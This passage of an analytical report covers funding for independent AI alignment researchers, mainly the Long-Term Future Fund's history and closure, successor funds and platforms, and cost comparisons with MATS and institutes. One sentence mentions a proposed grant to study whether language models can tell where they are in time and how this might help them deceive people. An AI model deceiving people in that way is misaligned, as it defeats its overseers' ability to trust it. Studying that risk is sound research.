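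| Joined an AI company | None identified | 0 |
| Continued alone on grants | None identified | 0 |
| No later outcome given | Five others | 5 |

The other five received about $110,000 in total. The largest sum was $60,000 for two people to write a paper defining what it means for an AI system to disempower someone, and the smallest was $3,000 for a study of a Chinese cybersecurity agency. Some of the five may have done good work that Manifund did not mention, so at least 4 out of 9 found a lasting position.

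The LTFF's 2023 grantees provide examples for some of the missing categories. Hoagy Cunningham joined Anthropic and Alex Turner joined Google DeepMind, though Turner became independent again in 2026. Bussmann failed to get a second grant but kept doing research.

Lightspeed's recipients are the hardest to follow. About 21 entries on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list pair a surname with a topic in technical alignment, such as "Payor Alignment Research" ($266,000) or "Nabeshima Interpretability Study" ($88,900). These entries total about $1.85 million, or 19% of what Lightspeed recommended. Each grant's purpose is still listed as undecided, with a note that a Lightspeed announcement will state it, so a donor cannot use the list to check whether these people did what they were paid to do.

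### Regranting in 2025 and 2026

Manifund is still operating and raised money in 2026 for another round. The Survival and Flourishing Fund still uses the S-Process. Lightspeed expected to run more rounds under its own name after 2023, but it is unclear whether it did. It is also unclear whether the Nonlinear Network and the ARM Fund still handle applications.

Individuals now receive a small part of Manifund's money. Manifund lists 146 regrants between April 2025 and June 2026, worth about $1.98 million. From their titles, 47 of these appear to have paid individuals or small informal teams for research, software, travel or a change of career. They came to about $395,000, or 20% of the total (21% in 2025 and 18% in the first half of 2026). Adding films, videos and other projects whose titles do not show who was paid would raise the share to 36% at most. Forethought, a research organisation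 that studies the transition to superintelligent AI, received $365,000, nearly as much as those 47 regrants combined.

The grants to individuals averaged about $8,400, enough for computing costs or a month or two of work. Regrantors gave more than $30,000 to only four projects, including $40,000 for a theoretical project on world models and $38,000 for general career support. Someone who wanted to work alone for a year, as Turner and Wentworth had done on LTFF money, would normally have needed another funder too.

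Even regrantors who want to support individuals do not always find enough of them. Hobbhahn became a regrantor in 2025 and planned to give mostly between $1,000 and $10,000 to small independent projects. He gave $20,000 for someone to spend several months writing software for testing AI models, and smaller sums for research on deception. But that December he gave $25,000, about half of what he had left, to Lightcone Infrastructure, though he admitted it was not the kind of project he had meant to fund.

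## How funders' judgment changed, 2018 to 2026

A funder may give less to individuals than planned, as Hobbhahn did, because it has lost faith in independent research, but also because money runs short, legal work piles up or researchers find jobs. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) often explained their reasons in public, so some of these causes can be separated, although the managers disagreed with one another throughout.

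### Gleave, Bergal and Habryka

In December 2020 a member of the public asked how the managers planned to help independent researchers stay independent. The questioner had seen few grants renewed and worried that grantees would return to universities or established organisations when their money ran out.

Adam Gleave wanted a compelling case that no organisation would suit an applicant, but said a grant could make someone easier to hire. Employers avoid risky candidates because firing people hurts morale and trial periods take up supervisors' time. A few months of funded work gives employers more evidence for judging a candidate. But Gleave did not want a large part of the field to work alone for years, because organisations offer structure and mentoring. If organisations were growing too slowly, Gleave preferred to help them grow faster. Gleave said this view would change if flourishing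 communities of independent researchers appeared. Gleave thought LessWrong and the Alignment Forum helped, but that working alone was still much worse than working for an organisation.

Asya Bergal was excited about funding independent work, partly because Bergal agreed with one participant's argument that AI safety had so few entry-level jobs that a person who failed to get one might still have done it well. Gleave also accepted that jobs were scarce, but concluded that grants should support people temporarily. Bergal's reason would weaken if organisations hired more people, even if Bergal thought no less of independent research.

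The same participant pointed out that the founders of the existing AI safety organisations had no AI safety mentors. This shows that some people can manage without a mentor, but it is weak evidence about the typical applicant, because people who tried to work without one and failed did not leave organisations behind.

Oliver Habryka took a third position. When a commenter later described the managers as sceptical of independent researchers, he objected that he knew of almost no other funder that had supported as many. He expected great work from some of them, but called independent research "a pretty big trap" for others, who would waste their talent and might have a bad time. The commenter suggested telling grantees that they could stop whenever they liked and return the rest of the money, which Habryka thought the fund had done a few times. In *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September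 2023)* (Zhang, 2023), a colleague of Zhang's confirmed that grantees could return money and sometimes did. This could help someone who discovers early, as Jay Bailey did, that the work doesn't suit them, provided they have something else to live on.

The LTFF's small size was another reason for its focus on small grants to individuals and new projects. Supporting just three organisations at $500,000 each would have used up almost the whole budget. Habryka also did not think the fund could check an organisation's work well enough to justify giving it $1 million every year. He wanted the LTFF to act more like an early investor, with other funders taking over once a project was established.

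### Why Bergal left

Bergal became chair in February 2021 and announced in 2023 that she was leaving. The fund made 34 grants from 211 applications (16%) in 2020, and 263 from 878 (30%) between March 2022 and March 2023. During the squeeze that followed, it accepted 19%. The applications may have differed in quality, but the acceptance rate was unusually high in 2022 and then returned to roughly its 2020 level.

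Most of Bergal's criticisms in the 2023 reflections were about how the fund worked. Managers with other jobs struggled to keep track of deadlines once people could apply at any time. Across all years, applicants had waited an average of 54 days for an answer. Managers also discussed grants with each other much less, and Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". Bergal was not convinced that people doing good research should also manage a fund, though some colleagues disagreed. A former manager commented that the fund should hire people with more time and less expertise, and was uneasy about busy people moving money within their own social circles with little supervision.

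None of this was an argument against independent research, but Bergal's examples of great grants suggest where she saw much of the fund's success: the forecasting website Manifold Markets, the podcast AXRP, Robert Miles, a forecasting tournament on existential risk, the machine learning researcher David Krueger, Vanessa Kosoy and MATS. Kosoy is the closest of these to a grant-funded independent alignment researcher.

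The timing of Bergal's departure was partly due to EA Funds' effort to become more independent of Open Philanthropy, where Bergal worked. As part of this, EA Funds announced that the chairs of the LTFF and a sister fund would step down, and that it was unlikely to let Open Philanthropy staff chair its funds again.

### Almost the only place to apply

According to Bergal and colleagues, Thomas Larsen, a fund manager, funded Joseph Bloom's independent research even though he thought organisations were better places to work. He was comparing independent research with Bloom's realistic alternatives, and would have decided differently if Bloom had had a job offer.

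In 2023 many applicants had few alternatives to the LTFF. The fund wrote on the EA Forum that, to its knowledge, no other funder concerned with the long-term future or effective altruism had made as many small grants over the previous year. Open Philanthropy had far more money but too few people to handle such applications. Bergal told Zhang's readers that only one person there worked full-time on technical AI safety grants, and that it had no open call for that kind of research. She estimated that only about 10% of the LTFF's higher-rated applicants had also applied to Open Philanthropy's programmes. A project's lack of Open Philanthropy funding was therefore little evidence that the project was bad.

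A guest manager who worked at ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argued in 2023 that the LTFF was "basically the only funder in this space". The manager knew of people interviewing for jobs making Anthropic's models more capable because they wanted work close to safety with some security. On this view, a shortage of grants was pushing safety researchers into AI companies.

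A colleague agreed, but only while money was so tight. With more money, the fund would again pay talented beginners to learn the basics, and more of them might end up speeding up AI development. So grants could either help or hurt the companies, depending on whether the extra money went to people who had already turned down a company job or to people who could not yet get one.

In late 2024 the Long-Term Future Fund still considered itself hard to replace. *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* describes the fund as the most obvious place, and sometimes the only place, to seek funding for a significant fraction of technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants usually ranged from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions, too much for one person. Manifund accepted small projects, but it could not promise that anyone with money would read a given proposal, and applicants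 had to explain themselves in public. The fund was making a case to donors, so it had a reason to stress the gaps in other funding, but it also described the other options in some detail.

### More jobs and more training

The same essay explains why the LTFF had begun to make fewer grants to people early in their careers. Courses such as BlueDot Impact's taught the basics, MATS provided mentors, and companies, universities and governments were hiring junior researchers earlier. The manager who wrote the essay welcomed this, admitting that "the experience of being a grantee can often be quite poor" and that trainees probably gained a lot from mentoring and an organised setting. Of the fund's public statements, this comes closest to Gleave's 2020 position.

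The LTFF planned to give more to people changing careers after some success elsewhere, and to trained researchers who could already do useful work. It would support these trained researchers even if they would get more done at an organisation. Usually more than two thirds of each MATS cohort applied to the fund, many with competitive proposals. People were now using grants less to enter the field and more to continue after a training programme.

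In Zhang's 2023 question session, an LTFF manager said that for many people just above the normal bar, the main expected benefit of a grant was the chance that they would turn out to be surprisingly good at alignment research, and that the work they did during the grant mattered less. A programme with mentors can also test how good someone is, and probably gives better information. Once MATS and similar programmes were testing newcomers, the LTFF had less reason to do so itself.

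Mechanistic interpretability went through a similar change in 2024, when Zhang and colleagues announced a higher bar for grants. They raised it because other funders and employers had become interested, thanks in part to the success of the LTFF's own grantees. The managers called it a mild to moderate adjustment and also wanted to encourage work on other approaches, but they remained broadly optimistic about interpretability research. The same proposal from an equally able applicant might therefore have won a grant in 2022 and been rejected in 2024.

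Independent projects still appeared among the applications. Long-Term Future Fund's *The Grant Decision Boundary*, which describes disguised versions of cases close to the funding bar, includes a published researcher's request for $60,000. The money would support six more months of independent work on whether language models can tell where they are in time, and how this might help them deceive people.

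### Independent of the companies

The 2024 essay gave another reason to fund outsiders, which had little to do with whether people work well alone. AI companies were paying for much of technical safety research through their own safety teams. Their employees, and anyone hoping to join them, might hesitate to criticise the companies. The LTFF wanted to fund some research outside the companies as a check on them, but admitted that its own money was far from enough. By its estimate, $1 million a year, split evenly, would support 5 to 10 people in training and 2 to 5 full-time independent researchers.

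For this purpose, a researcher needs freedom from the AI companies, but not from a supervisor or an employer. A university group or a nonprofit institute would do just as well, and might withstand pressure better. The argument is also in some tension with Gleave's idea that grants support people until they are hired. If the eventual employer is an AI company, the grantee has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The LTFF could count Hoagy Cunningham's move to Anthropic as a success in developing talent, but it also left one fewer researcher outside the companies.

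The fund hoped that governments would take over some of this role within three to five years, and the British government has started to. The UK AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which pays outside researchers to work on alignment. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and announced its first 60 grantees. If the project's entire £27 million went to those 60, the average grant would be £450,000, more than ten times the LTFF's average. The number of institutions suggests that most applicants already belonged to one, so while these researchers are independent of the AI companies, few are likely to be working alone.

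They are not fully independent of the companies' money either. OpenAI gave £5.6 million (about $7.5 million), which is 21% of the total, and Microsoft is also a partner. This matters less if the companies have no say in who gets a grant, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant might still hesitate to criticize a company that helps pay for it. An LTFF grantee whose stipend came from ordinary donors had less reason to worry about this.

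### The closure of the LTFF

People had discussed replacing the LTFF since at least January 2022. Most of the proposed replacements never got started or covered only part of its work. In 2026 the managers decided to close the fund anyway. Caleb Parikh announced this on 11 August, speaking for himself and noting that colleagues might disagree with some of his reasons.

One reason the Long-Term Future Fund closed was that more funders were working in the same area. When it started in 2017, few others made grants in AI safety. By 2026 several funders were handling large numbers of applications for technical research and career changes, and many more were asking how to give away billions of dollars from employees of AI companies. The fund had struggled with a shortage of money in 2023, but money was becoming plentiful by the time it closed.

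Parikh also thought the managers had better uses for their time. Habryka, for example, had just started a new funding platform. Parikh thought the field needed people who notice important things others have missed more than it needed extra hours of grant evaluation, which many people believed were necessary to spend the coming money well. Full-time grantmakers spend little time doing research or building organisations, so they find it hard to develop strong views of their own. This is nearly the opposite of the former manager's advice in 2023 to hire people with more time and less expertise. Both views have merit, because part-time experts may recognise a good idea that is unpopular, but the LTFF's applicants often waited a long time for them to review it.

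Parikh's remaining reason for leaving directly concerns independent researchers. Some of the grants that most excited Parikh, including grants to individuals, companies and projects close to politics, created legal work and risk for CEA, the charity that housed the fund. Parikh had gradually begun to choose which grants to consider based on what CEA could easily handle. In 2020 Habryka had named EA Funds' ability to pay individuals as one of its advantages over ordinary donors. EA Funds could still pay them in 2026, but doing so took more effort than Parikh wanted to keep making. Parikh called the trade-off reasonable for CEA and described leaving as a matter of preference.

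Parikh argued against the managers handing the LTFF's name to a new team, because the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people and their successors should earn their own reputation. Of the roughly $3.7 million remaining, the old managers kept control of about $2.8 million for existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million went to start the new fund.

### The Transformative AI Fund

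EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund on the same day (EA Forum, *Transformative AI Fund*, 2026). Lowe Lundin, who previously ran AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time, with Parikh as an adviser. Unlike the LTFF, it supports biosecurity and nuclear work only where it overlaps with AI.

EA Funds' main argument is that the field is short of organisations. It cites an estimate by the writer Nan Ransohoff that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. Organisations can absorb large sums by hiring people, but the field has many programmes that train researchers and few that help start organisations where they could work. The fund hopes small early grants will make starting one less risky, since founders often have to choose between months of uncertain fundraising and a safe job.

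Individuals can still apply. According to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*, grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000, and few exceed $300,000. Either of Kosoy's $100,000 LTFF grants would fall within the typical range, and Turner's $220,000 stipend would exceed it. But a fund that wants more organisations has a reason to prefer applicants who might start one. Jesse Hoogland's team, which became Timaeus, is the kind of result it wants. Someone like Wentworth, who asked for small sums to develop a theory over many years, would be eligible but isn't the kind of applicant its main argument is about.

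The new fund also started with only $0.9 million, enough for about 21 grants at the LTFF's average of about $43,000. It was raising more from the start and believed it could make good use of several times as much.

### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, brings together donors, applicants and grant evaluators. It uses the S-Process, the grantmaking method of the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightspeed Grants. Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away.

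Suppose one donor has $2 million for a funding round and another has $8 million, and both want a researcher to receive $50,000. They pay $10,000 and $40,000. If the larger donor wants the researcher to receive at most $30,000, they split that amount into $6,000 and $24,000, and the smaller donor adds the other $20,000.

Several features suit individuals. Applicants do not need to be charities, and a separate company can sign contracts with applicants who aren't, which deals with some of the paperwork that troubled Parikh. The blogger Zvi (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, notes that the application has only four required questions and that applicants can edit their answers later. Rounds take place about every three months, but donors can also give chosen people a budget for urgent grants, so a researcher without savings can start work before a round ends. If one of these people gives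 a researcher $10,000 and the next round awards the researcher $30,000, $10,000 of the award repays the budget and the researcher gets the other $20,000.

The evaluators' pay favours large grants. Lightcone Commons gives them 2% of the money they direct and keeps 3% for itself. An evaluator would earn $1,200 from a $60,000 stipend and $40,000 from a $2 million grant to an organisation, though the organisation would not take 33 times as long to check. Evaluators who care mainly about impact may ignore the difference, but the fee gives them no reason to look for obscure individuals.

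The platform expected to distribute about $20 million in its first round. Its donors included Jaan Tallinn, whom several of the 2023 channels had depended on, and Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving. The LTFF planned to contribute about $2 million of its remaining money, and it forwarded its open applications to the platform where the applicants had agreed. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's share to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest. One commenter replied that fees were a smaller problem than evaluators judging friends and former colleagues, which was inevitable in such a small field.

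Recommendations from the first round were due around 22 October 2026. It is unclear how much of the money went to individuals, or what Coefficient Giving's current policy on funding individuals is. Its $160 million grant to Resolution shows that it will spend a great deal on a new organisation, but not whether it would fund one person to work alone.

### Changed minds and changed circumstances

| Change | Main reason the managers gave | What could reverse it |
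|---|---|---|
| Higher funding bar, 2022–2023 | Shortage of money | More donations |
| Fewer grants to beginners, by 2024 | Better training and earlier hiring | Fewer places on courses or in jobs |
| Higher bar for interpretability, 2024 | Other funders and employers | Their losing interest |
| Less appetite for legally complex grants, by 2026 | Extra work and risk for CEA | Simpler procedures or a different legal body |

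These changes could all have happened without any manager thinking less of independent research. The LTFF lowered its funding bar again once donations recovered, and it would have had little reason to do so if its managers had lost confidence in the people they were funding.

The fund's outlook could also shift without anyone changing their mind, because its managers kept changing. Gleave and Evan Hubinger joined and left between June 2020 and mid-2023, while Matt Wage and Helen Toner left and Linchuan Zhang joined. Gleave had preferred organisations, and Hubinger had wanted good independent researchers to have something like tenure. Comparing the fund's 2020 and 2024 statements therefore partly means comparing different people's views.

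The managers did change their minds about narrower questions. Habryka concluded from Turner's results that he had been partly wrong about research directions he disliked. Zhang and colleagues record that Zhang became slightly more doubtful about anonymous grants, suspecting that some grantees asked for anonymity only because a public funder could be a nuisance, though another manager disagreed. Zhang also lost confidence that other organisations would soon replace the LTFF.

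The Transformative AI Fund's grants may show how much the legal obstacles mattered. Grants to individuals remain within the fund's scope, and Parikh understood that CEA was working to make them easier. If individuals still receive few grants once the paperwork is simpler, the new managers' preference for organisations will be a more likely explanation. The fund has promised quarterly reports that break down its grants by size and purpose, with the first due before the end of 2026.

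## What a result costs, alone and in an institution

The Transformative AI Fund's preference for organisations would be easier to judge if somebody knew what a research result costs in each setting. The simplest estimate divides the money a funder spent by the number of successes. It needs two corrections, because some successes would have happened without the grant and because other people often pay for part of the work:

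cost per success = (grants + inputs that others paid for) / (successes × share that needed the grant)

The inputs include mentors' time, offices, donated computing and the researcher's own savings.

### The early LTFF grants

Sempere rated 23 grants worth $803,650, and 11 of them did at least as well as expected, so each success cost about $73,000. If the six grants he had too little information to judge also succeeded, the figure falls to $47,000. The 11 successful grants averaged about $30,000 each, and the rest of the money went to grants that disappointed him or that he couldn't judge.

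If 30% of the successes would have happened anyway, and other people contributed 25 cents for every dollar the fund gave, the total cost is about $1 million for 7.7 successes, or $130,000 each. The 30% and the 25 cents are guesses, but accounting for either factor can only raise the cost per success.

These figures don't measure the cost per research result, because most of the grants did not pay for alignment research. Sempere also judged each grant by its own purpose, so a funder could lower its cost per success by backing easier projects.

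### A year of research in four settings

Newer figures let us compare the cost of a researcher's time, but not the cost of a result. The solo figure below is a six-month stipend close to the funding bar, from one of the Long-Term Future Fund's fictionalised cases of late 2024. The figure for an additional MATS fellow comes from Ryan Kidd, the programme's co-director, who gave it when raising money for 2026. The institute figure comes from Forethought's budget in its *2025 Fundraiser*.

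| Setting | Known cost | Cost per person per year | Main omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone on a grant | $60,000 for six months | $120,000 | Computing, office, grantmakers' time |
| MATS fellowship | $40,800 for about 12 weeks | $177,000 | Mentors' time |
| Nonprofit institute | $4.1 million for 12.93 full-time staff | $317,000 | Large-scale computing |
| AI company | Pay of $400,000, plus $96,000 for computing | $496,000 | Benefits, managers, most computing |

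The last row is a rough minimum. Its pay figure comes from Caleb Parikh's 2023 remark that some grantees could earn over $400,000 at AI companies. For computing, it uses the budget that MATS gives its fellows, though company researchers may use far more. Donors do not normally pay for company researchers, so a donor's practical choice is among the first three rows.

Forethought studies strategy rather than technical alignment, and some of its staff are not researchers. Its larger budget for 2026 would add about three people for $1 million, so an additional employee costs roughly as much as an existing one.

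MATS's *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations of about $20.9 million in 2025, when the programme took roughly 200 fellows a year. That is about $104,000 a fellow, more than twice Kidd's figure of $40,800 for each additional fellow. Donations are not the same as spending, and some of the money probably paid for extensions or later programmes, but the gap suggests that Kidd's figure leaves out much of the cost of running MATS.

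Employing a researcher at the institute costs 2.6 times as much as the solo stipend, so the institute has to make the researcher 2.6 times as productive to produce the same results per dollar. If the work also needs $96,000 of computing a year in either setting, the annual costs rise to $413,000 at the institute and $216,000 alone, and the institute has to make the researcher only 1.9 times as productive.

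### What MATS reports about its alumni

In the same appeal, Kidd wrote that 80% of alumni from before 2025 work on AI safety and that 10% have founded organisations or teams. He did not explain how MATS measured these figures. The programme's 2024 alumni survey is better documented. It had 72 respondents, 46% of the alumni of MATS's first four programmes.

| Outcome | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
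| Employed or interning in alignment | 49% |
| Doing alignment research independently | 29% |
| Had published alignment research during or since MATS | 68% |
| Said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS | 78% |
| Would have taken part without a stipend | 30% |

The first two rows add up to 78%, or about 56 people. There were roughly 157 alumni in all, so the true share could be from 36% (if no non-respondents were doing such work) to 90% (if all of them were). The most common type of publication was a LessWrong post.

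MATS surveyed its alumni again in 2025 and got 123 replies. An analysis on a MATS site treats the results as an upper bound, because successful alumni were more likely to answer. The text of the analysis lists connections and a stronger CV as the benefits alumni named most, but its table puts research and technical skill first.

Many alumni go on to work alone, so the first two rows of the cost table partly describe the same people at different times. MATS found that among the 36 fellows in the spring 2024 extension, 33% were doing independent research within five months and 17% had no job. Three quarters had published a paper, a forum post or some code.

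It is harder to tell what these people would have done without MATS. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) examined 17 training programmes, including MATS. None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters, a specialist in evaluation, considered MATS one of the more open programmes, but worried about the 30% who would have taken part unpaid. People that keen might well have entered the field anyway, in which case MATS's results partly reflect its skill at selecting them.

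Thomas-Walters proposed comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out. Programmes already have the application scores, and anyone can look up most applicants' later jobs and papers. The groups would be small, so several programmes would need to pool their data.

Kidd replied that MATS mainly tries to get people into safety careers faster, and that Coefficient Giving had done detailed but unpublished studies of MATS's impact. He usually compares MATS with what he thinks junior researchers would do without it, which is apply for grants, move to a city with many researchers and hope that a mentor answers their emails. He thought independent research was a worse option for many of the skilled applicants MATS rejected. This is plausible, but Kidd has an obvious interest in the answer, and the proposed study could test it.

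### Outside evaluations of the LTFF

The best-known outside evaluation of the LTFF after Sempere's examined how the fund chose its grants, not what they produced. Giving What We Can, which advises donors on where to give, wanted to know whether it could rely on the fund's judgment. The group's *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* reports that the LTFF had strong applicants, a good basic selection process and plenty of room for more money. The evaluators wanted the fund to answer applicants faster and explain its grants better in writing. They blamed both problems on the fund's difficulty keeping up with a surge of applications.

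Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF and divided the budget of a new fund for reducing catastrophic risks equally between the LTFF and a fund run by Longview Philanthropy. The evaluators found no good reason to prefer either. Longview's fund supported larger projects that were easier for donors to understand, so the equal split is not evidence about individuals in particular.

The evaluators spent an average of about ten working days on each organisation, including planning and correspondence. In the companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) acknowledged that the team had little expertise in the subject and that experts often disagree about whether a grant does good or harm. Townsend also disclosed that Giving What We Can belonged to Effective Ventures, as EA Funds then did. The recommendation is therefore modest evidence that the LTFF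 was a sensible place to give, but it provides no evidence about what a result costs.

The recommendation ended when the fund did. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* says the Transformative AI Fund needs its own evaluation, which is planned for early 2027. Giving What We Can had hoped to assess several grantmakers in this area in 2026, but only one of the eight it approached was ready.

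### What the next dollar buys

A donor deciding whether to give more needs to know about the projects that extra money would pay for, which are usually weaker than the average. In August 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund published invented but representative grants for different levels of fundraising. Five of them were research stipends:

| Money raised over six months | A stipend this would add | Cost | Cost per year |
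|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | A highly recommended theorist studying new ways that models fail | $55,000 for a year | $55,000 |
| $1 million | A researcher with a doctorate developing a new approach to interpretability | $120,000 for a year | $120,000 |
| $5 million | A gifted graduate testing models with a senior researcher | $75,000 for nine months | $100,000 |
| $7.5 million | A computer scientist moving into theory after an earlier grant produced little | $85,000 for a year | $85,000 |
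| $10 million | A junior engineer continuing alignment research at an institution | $40,000 for six months | $80,000 |

The cost of funding a researcher for a year depends mostly on their qualifications and where they live. It does not fall steadily as projects get weaker, so each further success tends to cost more. Suppose the fund's average grant, $34,600 in the year to March 2023, succeeds half the time. The expected cost per success is then $69,200. If the next applicant wants $60,000 and has a one in four chance of success, the expected cost per success rises to $240,000. However, the fund's ranking was rough, because managers only scored applications carefully if they were near the funding bar.

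A marginal grant can also look cheap when someone else pays the researcher's living costs. One of the fund's cases from late 2024 was $6,000 for a researcher to try replacing parts of a neural network with readable programs. The researcher had a full-time industry job and would work on the project only at weekends, so their salary covered the living costs that a stipend normally would.

The same problem affects MATS. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports that 50 people with experience in alignment valued one more MATS graduate at a median of $125,000, which the survey's organiser rounded to $100,000. One commenter pointed out that the rounded figure was four or five times the cost of adding a fellow, which implies a cost of $20,000 to $25,000 at the time. Using Kidd's later figure, the ratio is about 2.5.

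Another commenter objected that the survey asked about a typical graduate, while extra money pays for the last one admitted. The first commenter replied that mentors look for different things and rarely compete for the same people, so a larger budget may bring in a new mentor and a fellow who suits that mentor well. The first commenter thought an extra fellow was probably worth at least 80% as much as a typical one.

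### Selection, rare successes and training

MATS made about 120 offers to roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 5%. The LTFF accepted 19% of applications even in its lean period. If MATS fellows later do better than LTFF grantees, that may be because MATS started with stronger people. A donor who credits the whole difference to mentoring would then overpay for mentors.

Choosing people is also unreliable. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated the promise of 60 junior colleagues on a ten-point scale, once early on and again later. The average rating hardly changed, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points. The two who did best had first been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". A funder that backs only obvious talent would probably have missed at least one of them.

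This matters a lot if a few people produce most of the value. A cost estimate based on a small number of grants then depends mostly on whether the funder was lucky. Suppose one project in 50 is a hit worth 100 ordinary successes. There is a 63% chance that a sample of 23 grants, the number Sempere rated, would contain no hits. But if one of his 11 successes were a hit, the cost of an ordinary success would fall from $73,000 to about $7,300.

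Rare successes also complicate the study Thomas-Walters proposed, which would compare applicants near the cutoff. A commenter who had worked with ML4Good, another training programme, thought that the best three people in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 combined. The study would reveal nothing about those three. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. The study would therefore be more useful to a funder deciding whether to pay for ten more places than to one deciding whether the programme should exist.

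Several funders can also count the same success. Kidd names Apollo Research and Timaeus among the organisations that MATS alumni founded, and the LTFF or Manifund's regrantors supported people at both. Marius Hobbhahn believes Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". Jesse Hoogland thinks something like Timaeus's research would probably have existed anyway, but more than a year later. MATS can therefore reasonably claim much of the credit for Apollo's founding, but only for an earlier start to Timaeus's research.

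A fellowship pays for training as well as research. If 68% of fellows publish something, MATS spends about $60,000 on each fellow who publishes. Counting only the 78% of these fellows whose publication might not have happened otherwise raises this to $77,000. The similarity to the $73,000 for the early LTFF grants is a coincidence. The MATS figure combines 2026 costs with the publications of much earlier fellows, counts a single forum post as a success and assigns no value to the training.

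### Two rankings

The ranking of the options depends on what a donor assumes about the researcher and about training. The numbers of results below are invented to show this. In the first set, the solo researcher is experienced and has a clear plan, and only research finished during the grant counts. In the second, the solo researcher is a newcomer, and later research that the training makes possible also counts.

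| Option | Cost | Results, first set | Cost per result | Results, second set | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year alone | $120,000 | 1 | $120,000 | 0.4 | $300,000 |
| A MATS fellowship | $40,800 | 0.2 | $204,000 | 0.5 | $82,000 |
| A year at an institute | $317,000 | 1.5 | $211,000 | 1.3 | $244,000 |

Working alone is the cheapest option under the first set and the most expensive under the second. The first ranking could easily change. A fellowship costs about a third of a solo year, so it needs to produce 0.34 of a result to be equally cost-effective. It produces 0.2, so the training needs to be worth only another 0.14, or about seven weeks of the experienced researcher's time. A donor who thinks MATS saves a newcomer two months of mistakes should prefer the fellowship, unless mentors' unpaid time and the programme's fixed costs are large enough to change this.

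The rankings fit the LTFF's later practice of leaving more beginners to programmes such as MATS while still paying some trained people to work alone.

### AI agents and the price of strong models

AI systems that write code and run experiments could change these figures, since one person can now do work that used to need a small team. Jonah Larson, for example, used Claude to draft parts of TransformerLens. But there is little direct evidence of how much these systems have increased the output of independent alignment researchers.

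At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in AI safety. It concluded that automation was raising the standard people must meet to contribute. Employers may therefore have less use for a junior researcher whose main skill is running experiments. This is evidence about hiring, though, and a skilled researcher working alone might still gain a lot from automation.

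How much AI agents increase a researcher's output depends on what was slowing the researcher down, which in Bart Bussmann's case was not coding. Suppose coding and experiments take 40% of a researcher's time and agents make that work five times as fast. A project that took 100 days would then take 60 + 8 = 68 days, so output would rise by 47%. Agents that also helped choose good experiments would raise output further and replace some of what a mentor provides.

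Access to strong models can be cheap or very expensive, depending on the research. In March 2026 OpenAI gave MATS access to ChatGPT Pro and its coding tool Codex. MATS valued this access at $120,000, or $1,000 per fellow for a summer group of 120. If $4,000 a year of model access raised a solo researcher's output by 47%, the cost of a result in the first ranking would fall from $120,000 to about $84,000.

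Projects that train models or run many agents need much more. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses* (2024) records $660,000 for the projects of a single winter programme. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing over 12 weeks. By autumn, the computing budget was well above the stipend, at $8,000 a month compared with $5,000.

At the autumn rate, a year of computing costs $96,000, more than twice the LTFF's average grant. Adding it would raise the cost of the solo year to $216,000, and output would have to rise by 80% to keep the cost per result the same. If output rose by 47%, each result would cost about $147,000. Someone working alone would also have to find the money themselves, whereas a MATS fellow receives it as part of the fellowship.
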